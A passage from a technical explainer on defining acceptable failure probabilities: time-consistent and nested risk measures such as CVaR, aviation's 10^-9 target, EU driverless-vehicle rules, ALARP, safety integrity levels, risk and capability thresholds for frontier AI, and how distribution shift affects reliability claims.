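With this method, the system stops being cautious after a bad start, which a designer may not expect. Uğurlu notes that once the allowance is used up, the problem becomes risk-neutral, because every further unit of loss adds equally to the excess. The system would then choose a 1% chance of losing 90 over a sure loss of 1, which is the right choice for the CVaR of the whole run. The accumulated loss also has no natural upper limit, so the program may need to cover a very large number of extra states.

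When the requirement is a limit, the system can track its remaining risk budget instead. In the dynamic program of *Stochastic Optimal Control With Dynamic, Time-Consistent Risk Constraints*, the state includes a risk threshold r. At each step, the planner chooses an action and assigns a new threshold to each possible next state. The immediate constraint cost plus the risk of the new thresholds must be at most r. For a failure probability, this risk is the average of the new thresholds, weighted by the probability of each state. The delivery robot starts with a budget of 5% and can assign 50% to the case where the route is blocked and 0% to the case where it is clear, because 0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 0% = 5%. If it finds the route blocked, it has a budget of 50% and can try the passage.

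In the lottery example, the same method assigns a threshold of 100% after a win and 20% after a loss, which confirms the original plan. Chow and Pavone give a different solution, in which the person always saves and has an average satisfaction of 12. This appears to be a mistake, because their equation allows the better plan.

They also derive a rule that changes the threshold by the same amount as any change in the plan's risk. When the robot finds its route blocked, the risk of its plan rises from 5% to 50%, so the threshold rises by 45 percentage points. A plan that meets the threshold at the start therefore still meets it after every update. This means an operator cannot rely on the threshold to detect that a run has become dangerous, and has to monitor the current risk separately.

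### Nesting one-step risk measures

Andrzej Ruszczyński took a different approach in 2010 and changed the risk measure itself. Let Z₀, Z₁, …, Z_N be the losses at successive steps. A nested risk measure has the form

ρ(Z₀, …, Z_N) = Z₀ + ρ₀(Z₁ + ρ₁(Z₂ + … + ρ_{N−1}(Z_N) … )).

Each ρ_k is a coherent measure of the uncertainty in the next step only. The calculation starts with the last uncertain loss, replaces it with its risk, adds the loss before it, and repeats this back to the start. The resulting measure is always time-consistent. Chow and Pavone cite Ruszczyński's proof that, under weak assumptions, every time-consistent measure has this form.

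In a Markov risk measure, each ρ_k depends only on the current state and the transition probabilities from it. The best value of a state is then the minimum over actions of the immediate loss plus the one-step risk of the next state's value. Computing it requires no record of past losses or remaining budget. *A Framework for Time-Consistent, Risk-Sensitive Model Predictive Control* (Singh, Chow and colleagues, 2017) uses such measures in a controller that replans at every step by solving a convex problem. For systems with unknown transition probabilities, *Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Convex Risk Measures* (Coache and Jaimungal, 2022) trains neural networks to minimise nested risk, including for a robot that avoids obstacles.

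If every ρ_k is CVaR, the result differs from the CVaR of the total loss. In the coin example, the gamble has a CVaR of 3.67 in U, so its nested CVaR at the start is (0.5 × 10 + 0.25 × 3.67) / 0.75 = 7.89.

| Assessment, α = 0.75 | Sure loss in U | Gamble in U |
|---|---|---|
| CVaR of the total, at the start | 8 | 8.5 |
| CVaR in U | 4 | 3.67 |
| Nested CVaR, at the start | 8 | 7.89 |

Nesting removes the contradiction by selecting the gamble both times, even though that plan has the higher CVaR for the whole run. If a designer limited the total CVaR to 8, the nested method would select a policy that exceeds the limit.

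In other cases nesting is far more conservative. Suppose a loss of 100 occurs only if three independent faults happen one after another, each with probability 5%. All three happen in one run in 8,000. At α = 5%, the CVaR of the total is 100 × 0.000125 / 0.05 = 0.25. In the nested calculation, the system has a 5% chance of losing 100 after two faults, so the worst 5% of outcomes all lose 100 and the CVaR is 100. After one fault, it has a 5% chance of reaching a state valued at 100, so the CVaR is again 100. The same step at the start gives a nested CVaR of 100, which is 400 times the ordinary one.

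In the worst-case reading of CVaR, an adversary may make any complete run up to 1/α times as likely. Under nested CVaR, the adversary gets a new factor of 1/α at each step, so with α = 5% the factors multiply to 8,000 over the three faults. Nested CVaR is useful if the model may be slightly wrong at every step. A designer would use α = 1/1.1, or about 91%, at each step to protect against transition probabilities up to 10% higher than the model's. Using 5% instead would protect against probabilities up to 20 times the model's at every step.

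### Why CVaR cannot be its own nested version

Almost no coherent, law-invariant measure of the total loss is also time-consistent. A measure is law-invariant if the risk depends only on the probability distribution of the total loss. Uğurlu states a theorem that the expectation and the worst case are the only coherent, law-invariant measures that give the same result for every loss whether one applies them once to the total or step by step to the conditional distributions. The theorem assumes an atomless probability space, in which any event with positive probability can be divided into less probable ones, as with a random number from a continuous range.

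All of these conditions matter. Entropic risk is not coherent, but it is law-invariant and time-consistent because the exponential in each outer step cancels the logarithm of the step inside it. Nested CVaR is coherent and time-consistent but not law-invariant. For example, at α = 5%, a 0.25% chance of losing 100 has a nested CVaR of 5 if the loss depends on a single random event, but 100 if it happens only when two successive events, each with probability 5%, both occur.

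### A shortcut that can miss the best policy

In 2015 Yinlam Chow and co-authors proposed a method for minimising the ordinary CVaR that adds the current tail fraction to the state. Unlike the accumulated loss, this fraction always lies between 0 and 1, so a program can cover it with a grid. The method uses a formula that holds for any fixed policy:

CVaR_α(Z) = max over ξ of Σ p(s) ξ(s) CVaR_{αξ(s)}(Z | s).

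Here p(s) is the probability that the next state is s, and ξ(s) is the factor by which the adversary in the worst-case reading multiplies it. The tail fraction in state s becomes αξ(s). In the coin example, the adversary multiplies the probability of D by 4/3 and that of U by 2/3, so the tail fraction becomes 1 in D and 0.5 in U. The formula then gives 2/3 × 10 + 1/3 × 4 = 8 for the sure loss.

To find the best policy, Chow and co-authors had the program choose the best action for every state and tail fraction. Researchers used this method widely until *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) showed that it can give wrong answers, no matter how fine the grid is. This happens because the policy has to be fixed before the adversary chooses ξ, but the program lets the system choose its action after seeing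 ξ.

Their counterexample uses gains, so a higher CVaR is better, and α is 0.5. The system starts in one of two states with equal probability. In the first, it always gains 10. In the second, it can pass and gain nothing, or gamble, which loses 50 with probability 0.4 and gains 100 with probability 0.6. If it passes, the worst half of its runs gain 0. If it gambles, the worst half average −14, because 20% of all runs lose 50 and the other 30% gain 10. The best CVaR is therefore 0, but the program reports 4. At the tail fraction the program reaches, passing and gambling have the same computed value, so it may well return the gamble.

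The error is dangerous because, in this example, the program would report that a policy can meet a required CVaR of at least 2, when none can. According to Hau and colleagues, the error affects several later algorithms and an application to motion planning for automated vehicles. It does not affect methods that track accumulated losses or gains, and a similar decomposition for VaR is correct. They also find that a published decomposition for EVaR fails even for a fixed policy.

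Part of the approach's appeal was that a single policy, with the tail fraction as an input, would work for every initial value of α. Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, show that no algorithm can always find such a policy. They construct an MDP in which different initial values require different actions at the same state and tail fraction, so no single policy of this kind is optimal for all of them. They advise training a separate policy for each level of risk that matters. A designer can still compute the true CVaR of any policy, however it was produced, by fixing its actions for every possible history.

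### Whether inconsistency is a defect

Singh and colleagues consider time consistency desirable for automatic controllers and list three kinds of irrational behaviour that can occur without it. A system may deliberately seek losses, treat states as dangerous even though they are favourable under every outcome, or accept a problem as feasible when it is certain to become infeasible.

*A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control* illustrates the first kind with a limit on variance. A system loses 0 or 10 in its first step, with equal probability, and then loses 10 in its second. Its total loss is 10 or 20, with a variance of 25. If the limit is below 25, the system can meet it by losing 20 instead of 10 in the second step whenever it loses 0 in the first, so that the total is always 20. This example is a better argument against variance than against inconsistency,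 because the plan is already bad at the start and committing to it would not help. CVaR is monotone, so adding a loss can never reduce it.

The second kind does occur with CVaR. Suppose the requirement is a CVaR of at most 0 at α = 0.75. A fair coin flip leads either to a state with no loss or to a fair gamble between losing 1 and gaining 2. CVaR is 0 in both states, so the system meets the limit after the flip. At the start, however, CVaR is 0.25 / 0.75 = 0.33, which violates the limit.

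*Dynamic Capital Requirements for Markov Decision Processes* (Haskell, Gupta and Shao, 2024) collects the arguments against nested measures. Critics find them hard to interpret and justify, and unlike what decision makers mean by risk. They also require a designer to choose a one-step measure for every time and state. A single measure of the final outcome is easier to specify and closer to what people judge when deciding whether a result is acceptable. The example of the three faults supports this view, since few people would guess that a nested CVaR of 100 describes a risk of one in 8,000.

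Shapiro and Li show that almost any policy can be made consistent by choosing the later risk measures to suit it. They take a policy and assume that each alternative does no better than it in at least some outcomes. To assess any policy, their measure subtracts the given policy's losses from that policy's losses. For each alternative, it evaluates the difference over the outcomes in which that alternative does no better, and it then takes the highest result. Under this measure, the given policy has a risk of 0 in every state, and no other policy has a lower risk.

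In the coin example, suppose the gamble's outcome is settled whether or not the system gambles. If the sure loss is the given policy, the measure evaluates the gamble in the case where it loses 5.5, which is 1.5 more than the sure loss. If the gamble is the given policy, the measure evaluates the sure loss in the case where the gamble would lose nothing, so the sure loss is worse by 4. Either choice is therefore consistent under a measure built for it, so this kind of consistency is not evidence that a policy is safe. Shapiro and Li acknowledge that their measures depend on the policy and are not law-invariant.

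Whether to reapply a risk limit fixed before deployment depends largely on whom the limit protects. If a manufacturer promises that at most 5% of trips will fail, the promise covers all trips together, so the robot can try the passage without breaking the promise. Reapplying the limit at the blocked route would only stop deliveries that the promise allows. But if the robot carries passengers, those who reach the blocked route face a 50% risk, even though most passengers never get there. To protect them, a designer can add a limit on the risk from every state, using a nested PCTL threshold. With limits of 5% per trip and 20% from any non-failure state, the robot would have to turn back at the blocked route.

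## Choosing the acceptable failure probability

Nothing so far justifies the delivery robot's limits of 5% per trip and 20% from any state. The designer of a real system has to defend such numbers, as regulators of aircraft, power stations and cars have done for decades. They usually start from a risk that people already live with, decide how much of it the new system may cause, and divide that amount among the ways the system can fail.

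### One in a billion per flight hour

The best-known target in safety engineering is 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. Aviation regulators use it to limit the average probability of a catastrophic failure condition, such as the loss of all flight controls. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, traces the number to the certification of Concorde in the 1960s.

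The British regulators who certified Concorde put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours. They roughly estimated that 10% of these came from the aircraft's systems, and concluded that such accidents should happen less than once in ten million hours. That limit covered all catastrophic failure conditions together, so checking it meant analysing every hazard and adding up the results. To avoid this work, the regulators assumed that an aircraft has at most a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

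10⁻⁶ × 0.1 / 100 = 10⁻⁹.

An aircraft with 300 such conditions, each exactly at the limit, would have a total failure probability of 3 × 10⁻⁷ and miss the original target. Equal shares can also leave part of the allowed risk unused, because some conditions are much easier to prevent than others. The spacecraft, for example, used only 1.23% of its 3% risk budget.

The FAA adopted the approach in 1982 and still uses the Concorde values, but only for "statistically controllable" contributors to a hazard, such as parts that fail at known rates. It also requires that no single failure cause a catastrophe, however improbable the failure. Meeting a value is not enough if experience indicates that the failure condition can occur, and the values are not goals for the accident rate. The FAA keeps them because aircraft have proved acceptably safe in service when designers combined the values with fail-safe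 design and qualitative analysis.

This is a better argument than the original guesses, but it supports the number only as part of the whole method. A maker who copies 10⁻⁹ for a neural network cannot rely on that service record. A trained network's errors are also more like design errors than failures from wear, and aviation addresses design errors in software through a controlled development process instead of a failure rate.

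The FAA also limits the risk that remains after a first failure, much as the delivery robot's second limit does. Some failures can stay hidden for more than one flight and leave the aircraft one further failure away from catastrophe. After a hidden failure of this kind, the further failures that would then cause a catastrophe should have a total probability of about 10⁻⁵ per hour or less. For each further failure, the hidden failures that could combine with it should have a total probability of at most 1 in 1,000. A pair of failures that only just met both limits would have a probability of 10⁻⁸ per hour, which is above the 10⁻⁹ limit, so the designer still has to check that limit separately.

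The computer scientist John Rushby derives the same 10⁻⁹ from the life of a fleet. He takes 100 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, which makes about 10⁷ hours. Suppose hazard analysis finds ten potentially catastrophic failures in each of ten subsystems. For the designer to expect none of these 100 failures during the life of the fleet, each must have a probability of no more than about 10⁻⁹ per hour.

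"Expects none" is optimistic here, because if each of the hundred failures has the maximum allowed probability, the fleet will have an average of one over its life, and the probability of at least one is about 63%. With 1,000 aircraft the average would be ten. Rushby's method therefore sets a stricter limit for a larger fleet, while the Concorde method sets the same limit for every fleet. This difference matters for software because a company can copy it onto a million machines.

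### From an existing risk to a target

The Concorde calculation is one case of a general formula:

target = baseline × improvement factor × share / number of hazards.

The baseline is the existing risk per unit of exposure. The improvement factor is 1 if the new system is allowed to be as dangerous as the old one and 0.1 if it has to be ten times as safe. The share is the part of the total risk that the system is allowed to cause. The Concorde regulators in effect used an improvement factor of 1, because they allowed aircraft systems to cause the same 10% of accidents that such systems already caused. If each of the four inputs is wrong by a factor of two and the errors all shift the target in the same direction, the target is wrong by a factor of 16.

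European rules for driverless vehicles leave most of this calculation to the manufacturer. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), a manufacturer must show that its vehicle is free of unreasonable risk, defined as an overall risk higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. This definition implies an improvement factor of 1. A footnote suggests 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation as an indicative limit, based on EU accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars.

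A rough calculation suggests that the indicative limit is the right order of magnitude. The EU has about 20,000 road deaths a year. If 250 million vehicles each drive 300 hours a year, the rate is 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, so the limit may be somewhat stricter than the average for all driving.

The average may still be the wrong baseline for a particular service. Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426*, guidance from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, stress that 10⁻⁷ is only an example. A manufacturer can derive a figure better suited to its own type of service, country and operating conditions, and need not use data from services that are not truly comparable. For instance, a slow shuttle on a fixed urban route has little in common with a truck on a motorway.

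Average accident data also include drunk and tired drivers. The regulation directs manufacturers to also consider the performance of competent and careful drivers, where data exist, and Ciuffo and colleagues note that the 10⁻⁷ figure does not reflect this performance. If careful drivers cause half as many deaths per hour as the average driver, using them as the baseline halves the target. Under the guidance, manufacturers may also allow for the public's lower tolerance of crashes by automated vehicles, and tightening the criterion over time may be good practice.

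*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended these rules in March 2026 without changing the 10⁻⁷ example. It aligns some definitions with the United Nations' developing framework for vehicle rules and adds requirements for automated valet parking. A parking system may not exceed 30 km/h and must avoid all collisions with road users or obstacles that cut in, cross its path or stand in its way. Tests can reveal a violation of this "never" requirement but cannot prove that none will occur. In practice, the approval authority sets pass and fail criteria for a list of scenarios.

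The earlier scheme allowed at most 1,500 registrations per vehicle type a year, but the new requirements prepare for approving valet parking systems in unlimited numbers. A per-hour limit permits more total deaths as the fleet grows, so a regulator who lifts a cap on registrations may also want to reconsider the per-hour limit.

### Where regulators find a baseline

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reviews how several industries set risk limits. Some regulators looked at the risks people take in everyday life, such as driving, or at those society accepts from industries with similar benefits. Most seem to have copied limits from other industries or countries. A few weighed costs against benefits.

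Everyday risks are an imperfect guide to an acceptable failure probability. A driver gets something in return for the risk of driving and has some control over it, whereas a pedestrian in front of a driverless car has no such benefit or control.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission avoided part of this problem by making its limit a small fraction of the existing risk. Its safety goals limit the risk that a reactor accident kills a given person living nearby to 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents. If other accidents kill 5 people in 10,000 a year, the limit is 5 in 10 million. A supporting objective limits severe damage to the reactor core to about one event in 10,000 reactor-years. If core damage occurs at that rate, the containment building and evacuation must keep the probability that it kills a given neighbour to at most 1 in 200.

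A hundred reactors that only just met the core-damage figure would together have an average of one core-damage accident per century. According to Koessler and colleagues, the commission also compared nuclear power with coal, its main competitor for generating electricity. The commission uses the safety goals to decide whether nuclear plants in general need new requirements.

Many regulators limit the risk to an individual to one in a million per year, but most of them copied this figure rather than deriving it independently. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence that the figure is right. They agree much less about accidents that kill many people at once. For accidents with 1,000 deaths, acceptable probabilities range from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹¹ per year, depending on the industry and the country.

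Shipping regulators used a cost-benefit method. They estimated from aviation how much benefit society seems to require for each death, measuring benefit by company revenue. If the ratio were one death per billion euros of revenue, a type of ship that earned 500 million euros a year would be allowed to cause one death every two years. Koessler and colleagues doubt that this method would work for AI, because revenue may not reflect benefits such as scientific discoveries.

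### Tolerable risks and the ALARP principle

A single limit gives an operator no reason to improve a system that already meets it. British regulators use two limits instead. As Koessler and colleagues report, the UK's nuclear regulator considers a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 a year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between these limits, the operator must reduce the risk until the cost of any further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit, a standard known as "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP).

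Suppose a plant exposes each of 1,000 people to a risk of death of 1 in 100,000 a year, or an average of 0.01 deaths a year. A new safety system would halve this risk for 40 years and so prevent 0.2 deaths on average. If the regulator values preventing a death at £2 million, the benefit is £400,000. The operator should probably install the system even if it costs £600,000, because that cost, though more than the benefit, is hardly grossly disproportionate to it. The operator could refuse if the system cost £20 million.

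The example also shows why critics call ALARP vague, since ALARP gives no clear answer for a system that costs £2 million. Other critics say it encourages harmful caution and holds back innovation. For learned systems, ALARP has the advantage of becoming stricter as safeguards get cheaper. If a new filter could halve a model's failure probability at almost no cost, a developer who follows ALARP has to use it even if the model already meets the upper limit.

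### Dividing the total among causes

Engineers still have to turn a limit on the whole system into a limit on each part. IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, sorts safety functions into four levels, each ten times as strict as the one before. For functions that work continuously, level 1 allows 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour and level 4 allows 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸. For functions that rarely have to act, such as an emergency shutdown, the standard limits the probability of failure each time the function has to act, from 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ at level 1 down to 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ at level 4.

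The designer finds the level by comparing the risk without the safety function to the acceptable risk. Suppose a chemical tank would overflow once in ten years without an automatic shutdown, and its owner can accept one overflow in 5,000 years. The shutdown may then fail at most one time in 500, a probability of 0.002, which falls in level 2.

ISO 26262, the corresponding standard for cars, has a target of fewer than 10⁻⁸ failures per hour for the most critical hazards, but the target covers only random hardware faults. Ciuffo and colleagues separate these faults from security attacks and from functional insufficiencies, in which every part works as built but the design is not good enough. For example, a camera's range may be too short in the rain, or the specification may omit a situation that the car later encounters. A neural network that fails to detect a pedestrian is also a functional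 insufficiency, so a car can meet the hardware target and still be far too dangerous.

If a failure requires several insufficiencies to occur at once, the guidance allows a manufacturer to divide the limit among them, provided that the design makes them independent to some degree. Suppose a collision requires both the camera and the radar to miss an obstacle, and each misses one obstacle in 10,000. If the misses are independent, both sensors miss the same obstacle with probability 10⁻⁸. The manufacturer then only has to demonstrate two rates of 10⁻⁴, which takes far less testing than demonstrating 10⁻⁸ directly.

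Now suppose both sensors miss obstacles only in one kind of bad weather, which occurs in 1% of encounters, and each misses 1% of the obstacles in that weather. Each sensor still misses one obstacle in 10,000 overall, but both miss the same obstacle with probability 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁶. This is a hundred times the previous figure, even though the misses are independent within the bad weather. Two networks trained on the same data may share weaknesses in the same way. The FAA warns that independence may not exist in practice and tells designers to look for common causes, such as a shared specification error or equipment installed too close together.

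The limit on each part also depends on how many risks the designer counts together. US regulators once set a limit of 30 × 10⁻⁶ for each of three rocket launch hazards (explosive debris, toxic release and blast). They later replaced these with a single limit of 10⁻⁴ for all three combined. The old limits added up to 90 × 10⁻⁶, so the total allowed risk stayed almost the same, even though the new limit is more than three times each old one.

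### Choosing the unit

The indicative limit for driverless vehicles allows an average of three deaths a year in a fleet of 10,000 vehicles that each drive 3,000 hours. The same limit looks very different in other units:

| Unit of exposure | Average deaths at the limit |
|---|---|
| One hour of operation | 10⁻⁷ |
| One 10 km trip at 50 km/h | 2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| One 10 km trip at 20 km/h | 5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| One vehicle for a year | 3 × 10⁻⁴ |
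| 10,000 vehicles for a year | 3 |
| One decision, at ten per second | 2.8 × 10⁻¹² |

An hourly limit permits more risk per trip when the vehicle drives slowly. An operator could lower its hourly failure rate by letting vehicles idle in a car park with the system switched on. Ciuffo and colleagues accept limits per kilometre or per trip as alternatives, and passengers probably care most about the risk per trip.

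Aviation has a similar problem because its limit is an average over the flight. If a failure can happen only during landing, the limit allows it a probability of 10⁻⁸ per landing after a ten-hour flight but only 10⁻⁹ after a one-hour flight, even if the two landings are the same.

A driving network doesn't need an accuracy of 99.9999999997% per decision, as one might infer from the last row of the table, because most wrong decisions do no harm. No test could show such an accuracy anyway. Suppose a network misses pedestrians in one camera frame in a thousand, and the car hits a pedestrian only after 20 misses in a row. If the misses are independent, the probability that a given sequence of 20 frames contains only misses is 10⁻⁶⁰. But if the network sees most pedestrians in every frame and one in a thousand in none, perhaps because of unusual clothing, the probability is 10⁻³. The accuracy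 per frame is 99.9% in both cases, so it is almost useless for predicting how often the car will hit someone.

The definition of the failure event also matters. The European figure limits the average number of deaths, so one crash that kills five people counts as much as five crashes that kill one each. If a maker instead limits the probability of a fatal crash, a crash that kills five people counts the same as a crash that kills one. Many regulators have separate limits for accidents with several deaths.

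### Numeric limits for frontier AI

Companies that develop frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, also accept some risk whenever they release a model. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to define thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. They did not specify whether they would define the thresholds by risk or by something else.

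Koessler and colleagues compare two main options. A risk threshold limits the probability and severity of harm. For example, it might allow a new model to raise the annual probability of a successful attack on a power grid by at most one percentage point. A capability threshold describes something a model can do, such as guide an amateur through such an attack. If a model reaches it, the developer must have certain safeguards in place. (Regulators also use the amount of computation spent on training, such as 10²⁵ operations in the EU's AI Act, but Koessler and colleagues think this is useful only for selecting models that need a closer look.)

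The best argument for risk thresholds is that they concern harm directly. A capable model may do little damage if few people want to misuse it or if society is well prepared, and a capability threshold may not account for either factor. A common unit such as expected deaths also lets a company compare biological risks with cyber risks and put its safety effort where it helps most, although consistent risk estimates would allow this even without a threshold. A company that sets its limit in advance will find it harder to decide, after seeing an estimate, that the risk was always acceptable. It can also meet the limit with whichever safeguards work best.

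The main objection is that nobody can yet estimate these risks reliably. The Concorde regulators had accident records, but there are few past incidents that show how often AI will contribute to a catastrophe, so developers depend on expert judgement and models of how harm might occur. A strict threshold also gives a company a reason to produce a low estimate. Koessler and colleagues suggest dividing a risk into steps and asking different experts about each, so that no expert controls the result. For biological weapons, they list five steps, from having the idea to releasing the weapon. Dividing the estimate this way makes manipulation harder, but if all five probabilities are too low by a factor of two, their product is too low by a factor of 32.

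Someone also has to decide which harms count. Koessler and colleagues suggest that a threshold could include harm by malicious users but exclude jobs lost to automation. For existing dangers such as cyberattacks, they prefer to limit the absolute increase in harm that the model causes, because 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more deaths from shark attacks. A threshold covering 12 months would fit a company's business cycle but could miss a weapon that takes several years to build. Setting the limit requires difficult value judgements, for instance about future generations. Companies already make these judgements implicitly each time they release a model, so the difficulty is a weak reason to avoid an explicit number.

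Koessler and colleagues conclude that, until risk estimates become more reliable, companies should base their decisions mainly on capability thresholds and use risk thresholds to help set them, as one consideration among several. For example, suppose 50 groups a year try to disable a power grid and each succeeds with probability 0.1%. The probability that at least one succeeds is about 4.9%. If the risk threshold allows a model to add one percentage point to this, each group's probability can rise to about 0.12%. The developer would then set the capability threshold at the level of skill that gives attackers this much help.

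No realistic test could measure such a small change directly, so the developer would have to infer it from the model's performance on related tasks. The calculation also assumes that the number of groups stays the same. If the model attracted another 50 groups without making any of them more skilful, the annual probability would rise to about 9.5%, and a test of the model's capabilities would not reveal the increase.

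### What developers and the EU code use

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reports that, in practice, developers mostly rely on capability thresholds. In the 2025 frameworks it discusses, crossing one of Meta's thresholds leads to decisions such as stopping development or withholding a model, while crossing one of Anthropic's or OpenAI's triggers particular safety and security standards. These differences make it hard for outsiders to compare the risks that companies accept. In aviation, by contrast, the regulator sets the acceptable failure frequency for every manufacturer.

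Ziosi and colleagues also object that capability thresholds show that harm is possible but often leave out how likely it is, which makes safeguards hard to calibrate. A capability threshold alone doesn't specify how much risk the safeguards must prevent, but this can be calculated from a limit on added risk and an estimate of the risk the model would add. If a model would add two percentage points to an annual risk and the limit is one, its safeguards must prevent at least half of the added risk.

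Many developers assess only the risk that a model adds to a baseline, which for some is human performance, for others their own previous model, and for others a competitor's model. A moving baseline can hide a large increase in risk. If each new model raises the risk by 10% over the one before, ten releases raise it by about 160%, though each increase looks small. A fixed baseline, such as the risk in a particular year, would avoid this.

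The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers to set criteria for acceptable risk and to include a safety margin. The margin has to allow for models that improve after the assessment, tests that fail to bring out a model's full abilities, and safeguards that users get around. Ziosi and colleagues find that company frameworks often lack such a margin.

The code does not prescribe a number or require one. A developer may describe a risk with a probability distribution, a score such as "moderate", or a combination such as "unlikely" and "high impact". This flexibility makes sense for harms that are hard to quantify, such as discrimination. But one reader may take "unlikely" to mean 1 in 10 and another 1 in 1,000, and it is unclear how to add a safety margin to a word. If the limit were 1% and the estimate could be too low by a factor of three, the developer could add a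 margin by requiring an estimate of at most 0.33%.

Company frameworks also tend to assess each risk separately without stating the total. A model that just meets a 1% limit for each of ten kinds of catastrophe could have a total risk of up to 10%. The Concorde regulators had the same problem with their hundred failure conditions, so they set the total first and divided it among them. AI developers could do the same even with a rough count of the risks.

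## Stating which distribution the probability refers to

A failure probability depends on the reference distribution as well as on the system, as with the office robot that intrudes less often in August. This is true even if nothing inside the system is random. Littlewood (2000) explains in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that a faulty program may fail every time it receives a certain input, but its failures are unpredictable because nobody knows when that input will next arrive. The same operating system can therefore be much more reliable at one site than at another.

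### Operational profiles

An operational profile lists the ways people use a system and the probability of each. John Musa described these profiles in 1993 for software testers, who draw their test cases in proportion to those probabilities. Suppose a language-model agent manages files at two offices, and a session fails if the agent destroys something the user wanted to keep.

| Kind of session | Failure probability | Share at office A | Share at office B |
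|---|---|---|---|
| Finding files | 10⁻⁵ | 90% | 60% |
| Editing files | 10⁻⁴ | 9.9% | 30% |
| Deleting files | 10⁻² | 0.1% | 10% |
| Overall failure probability | | 2.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.04 × 10⁻³ |

The same agent easily meets a limit of 10⁻⁴ at office A and misses it by a factor of ten at office B.

This calculation assumes that deletions fail equally often at both offices, which may be wrong if B's users give vaguer instructions. Littlewood wrote that reliability models could not yet be used to predict a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another. A profile allows such a prediction only if its categories capture everything that affects the failure rate.

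A reference distribution also needs a population and a period. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI study by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, estimates how often ChatGPT misbehaves. The figures cover users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and exclude Temporary Chats, business accounts, API use and conversations with attached files. The period matters because the rates typically varied more while a single model was in use than between models, although changes to the instructions OpenAI gives the model may explain part of this.

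### Averages and groups

A system can have a low average failure rate and still fail often for a small group. Suppose a specification allows the doors of a driverless shuttle to close on at most 0.1% of passengers. The doors close on 0.01% of passengers who walk and 5% of those who use a wheelchair. If 1% of passengers use a wheelchair, the average is about 0.06%, so the shuttle meets the limit. In general, an average limit of ε allows a group that makes up a share w of all use to have a failure probability of up to ε/w, which is 10% here.

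A designer can instead apply the limit to each group separately. This protects wheelchair users and makes the requirement less dependent on the reference distribution. If the failure probability is at most ε in every group, the average is also at most ε, whatever the groups' shares. Similarly, a PCTL limit that holds from every starting state holds for any distribution of starting states.

Testing a separate limit for each group takes more evidence than testing one overall limit. According to *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015), a limit of 0.1% at 95% confidence requires 3,000 trials without a failure. Twenty groups would need 60,000 trials. A tester who picked passengers at random would need about 300,000 to include 3,000 wheelchair users, so recruiting each group separately is better.

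Within each group, the limit still applies to an average. Designers can divide the groups further, but ten yes-or-no characteristics produce 1,024 combinations, most of which will have few members to test.

### How far a guarantee carries over

Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the distribution of future inputs must be identical to the one that produced the test record, not merely similar. They describe software that stops doing its normal job when a special combination of inputs switches on its maintenance mode. The test record doesn't contain this combination because maintenance isn't counted as normal use. If a new customer's equipment occasionally sends it, the software will fail there, even though the inputs are otherwise the same.

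Two bounds show how much a difference can matter. The total variation distance d between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. Failure is an event, so if its probability was at most ε in testing, it is at most

ε + d

in use. If no situation is more than M times as likely in use as in testing, the failure probability in use is at most

Mε.

The distance bound explains why Ladkin and Littlewood are so strict. If the maintenance input arrives in one session in a thousand and nothing else changes, d is 0.001. That hardly matters for a limit of 1%, but it is a million times larger than 10⁻⁹, so the bound can no longer support a claim that small.

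Suppose ε = 10⁻⁴ and 1% of use comes from a kind of situation that nobody tested, in which the system fails 10% of the time. The failure probability in use is

0.99 × 10⁻⁴ + 0.01 × 0.1 ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻³,

or eleven times the tested figure. The distance bound gives 0.0101, which is correct but about nine times too high. The ratio bound gives nothing, because a situation with zero probability in testing has become infinitely more likely.

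The ratio bound is tighter when the system meets the same situations in use as in testing, but in different proportions. For example, if it rained on 10% of test days and rains on 20% of days in use, M is 2 and the ratio bound gives a failure probability of at most 2 × 10⁻⁴. The distance is 0.1, so the distance bound is above 10%.

Neither d nor M is easy to establish. If one session in 10,000 is of a new kind, there is a 5% chance that a sample of 30,000 sessions will include none of that kind. By Ladkin and Littlewood's table, 30,000 sessions without a failure are enough to show with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below 10⁻⁴. Checking that the distribution has hardly changed can therefore take as much data as measuring the failure probability again.

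A description of the situations may also omit something that matters. Ladkin and Littlewood mention software whose developer assured assessors that it did not depend on GPS signals. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working properly. Comparing the recorded inputs at two sites would not have revealed that one had poor GPS reception.

### Correcting for a known shift

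If a tester knows the ratio of each situation's probability in use to its probability in testing, importance weighting can correct the estimate for the change in distribution. It multiplies each test result's weight by that ratio. For the file agent, a deletion is 100 times as likely at office B as at office A, so each deletion in A's records counts 100 times. The method also requires that every situation in use had some chance of appearing in the tests, and that the failure probability in each situation stay the same.

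Large weights make the estimate unreliable. In 100,000 sessions, office A has only about 100 deletions, as many as office B has in 1,000 sessions. If one more deletion fails, the estimate for B rises by 0.1 percentage points, which is as large as the failure probability itself.

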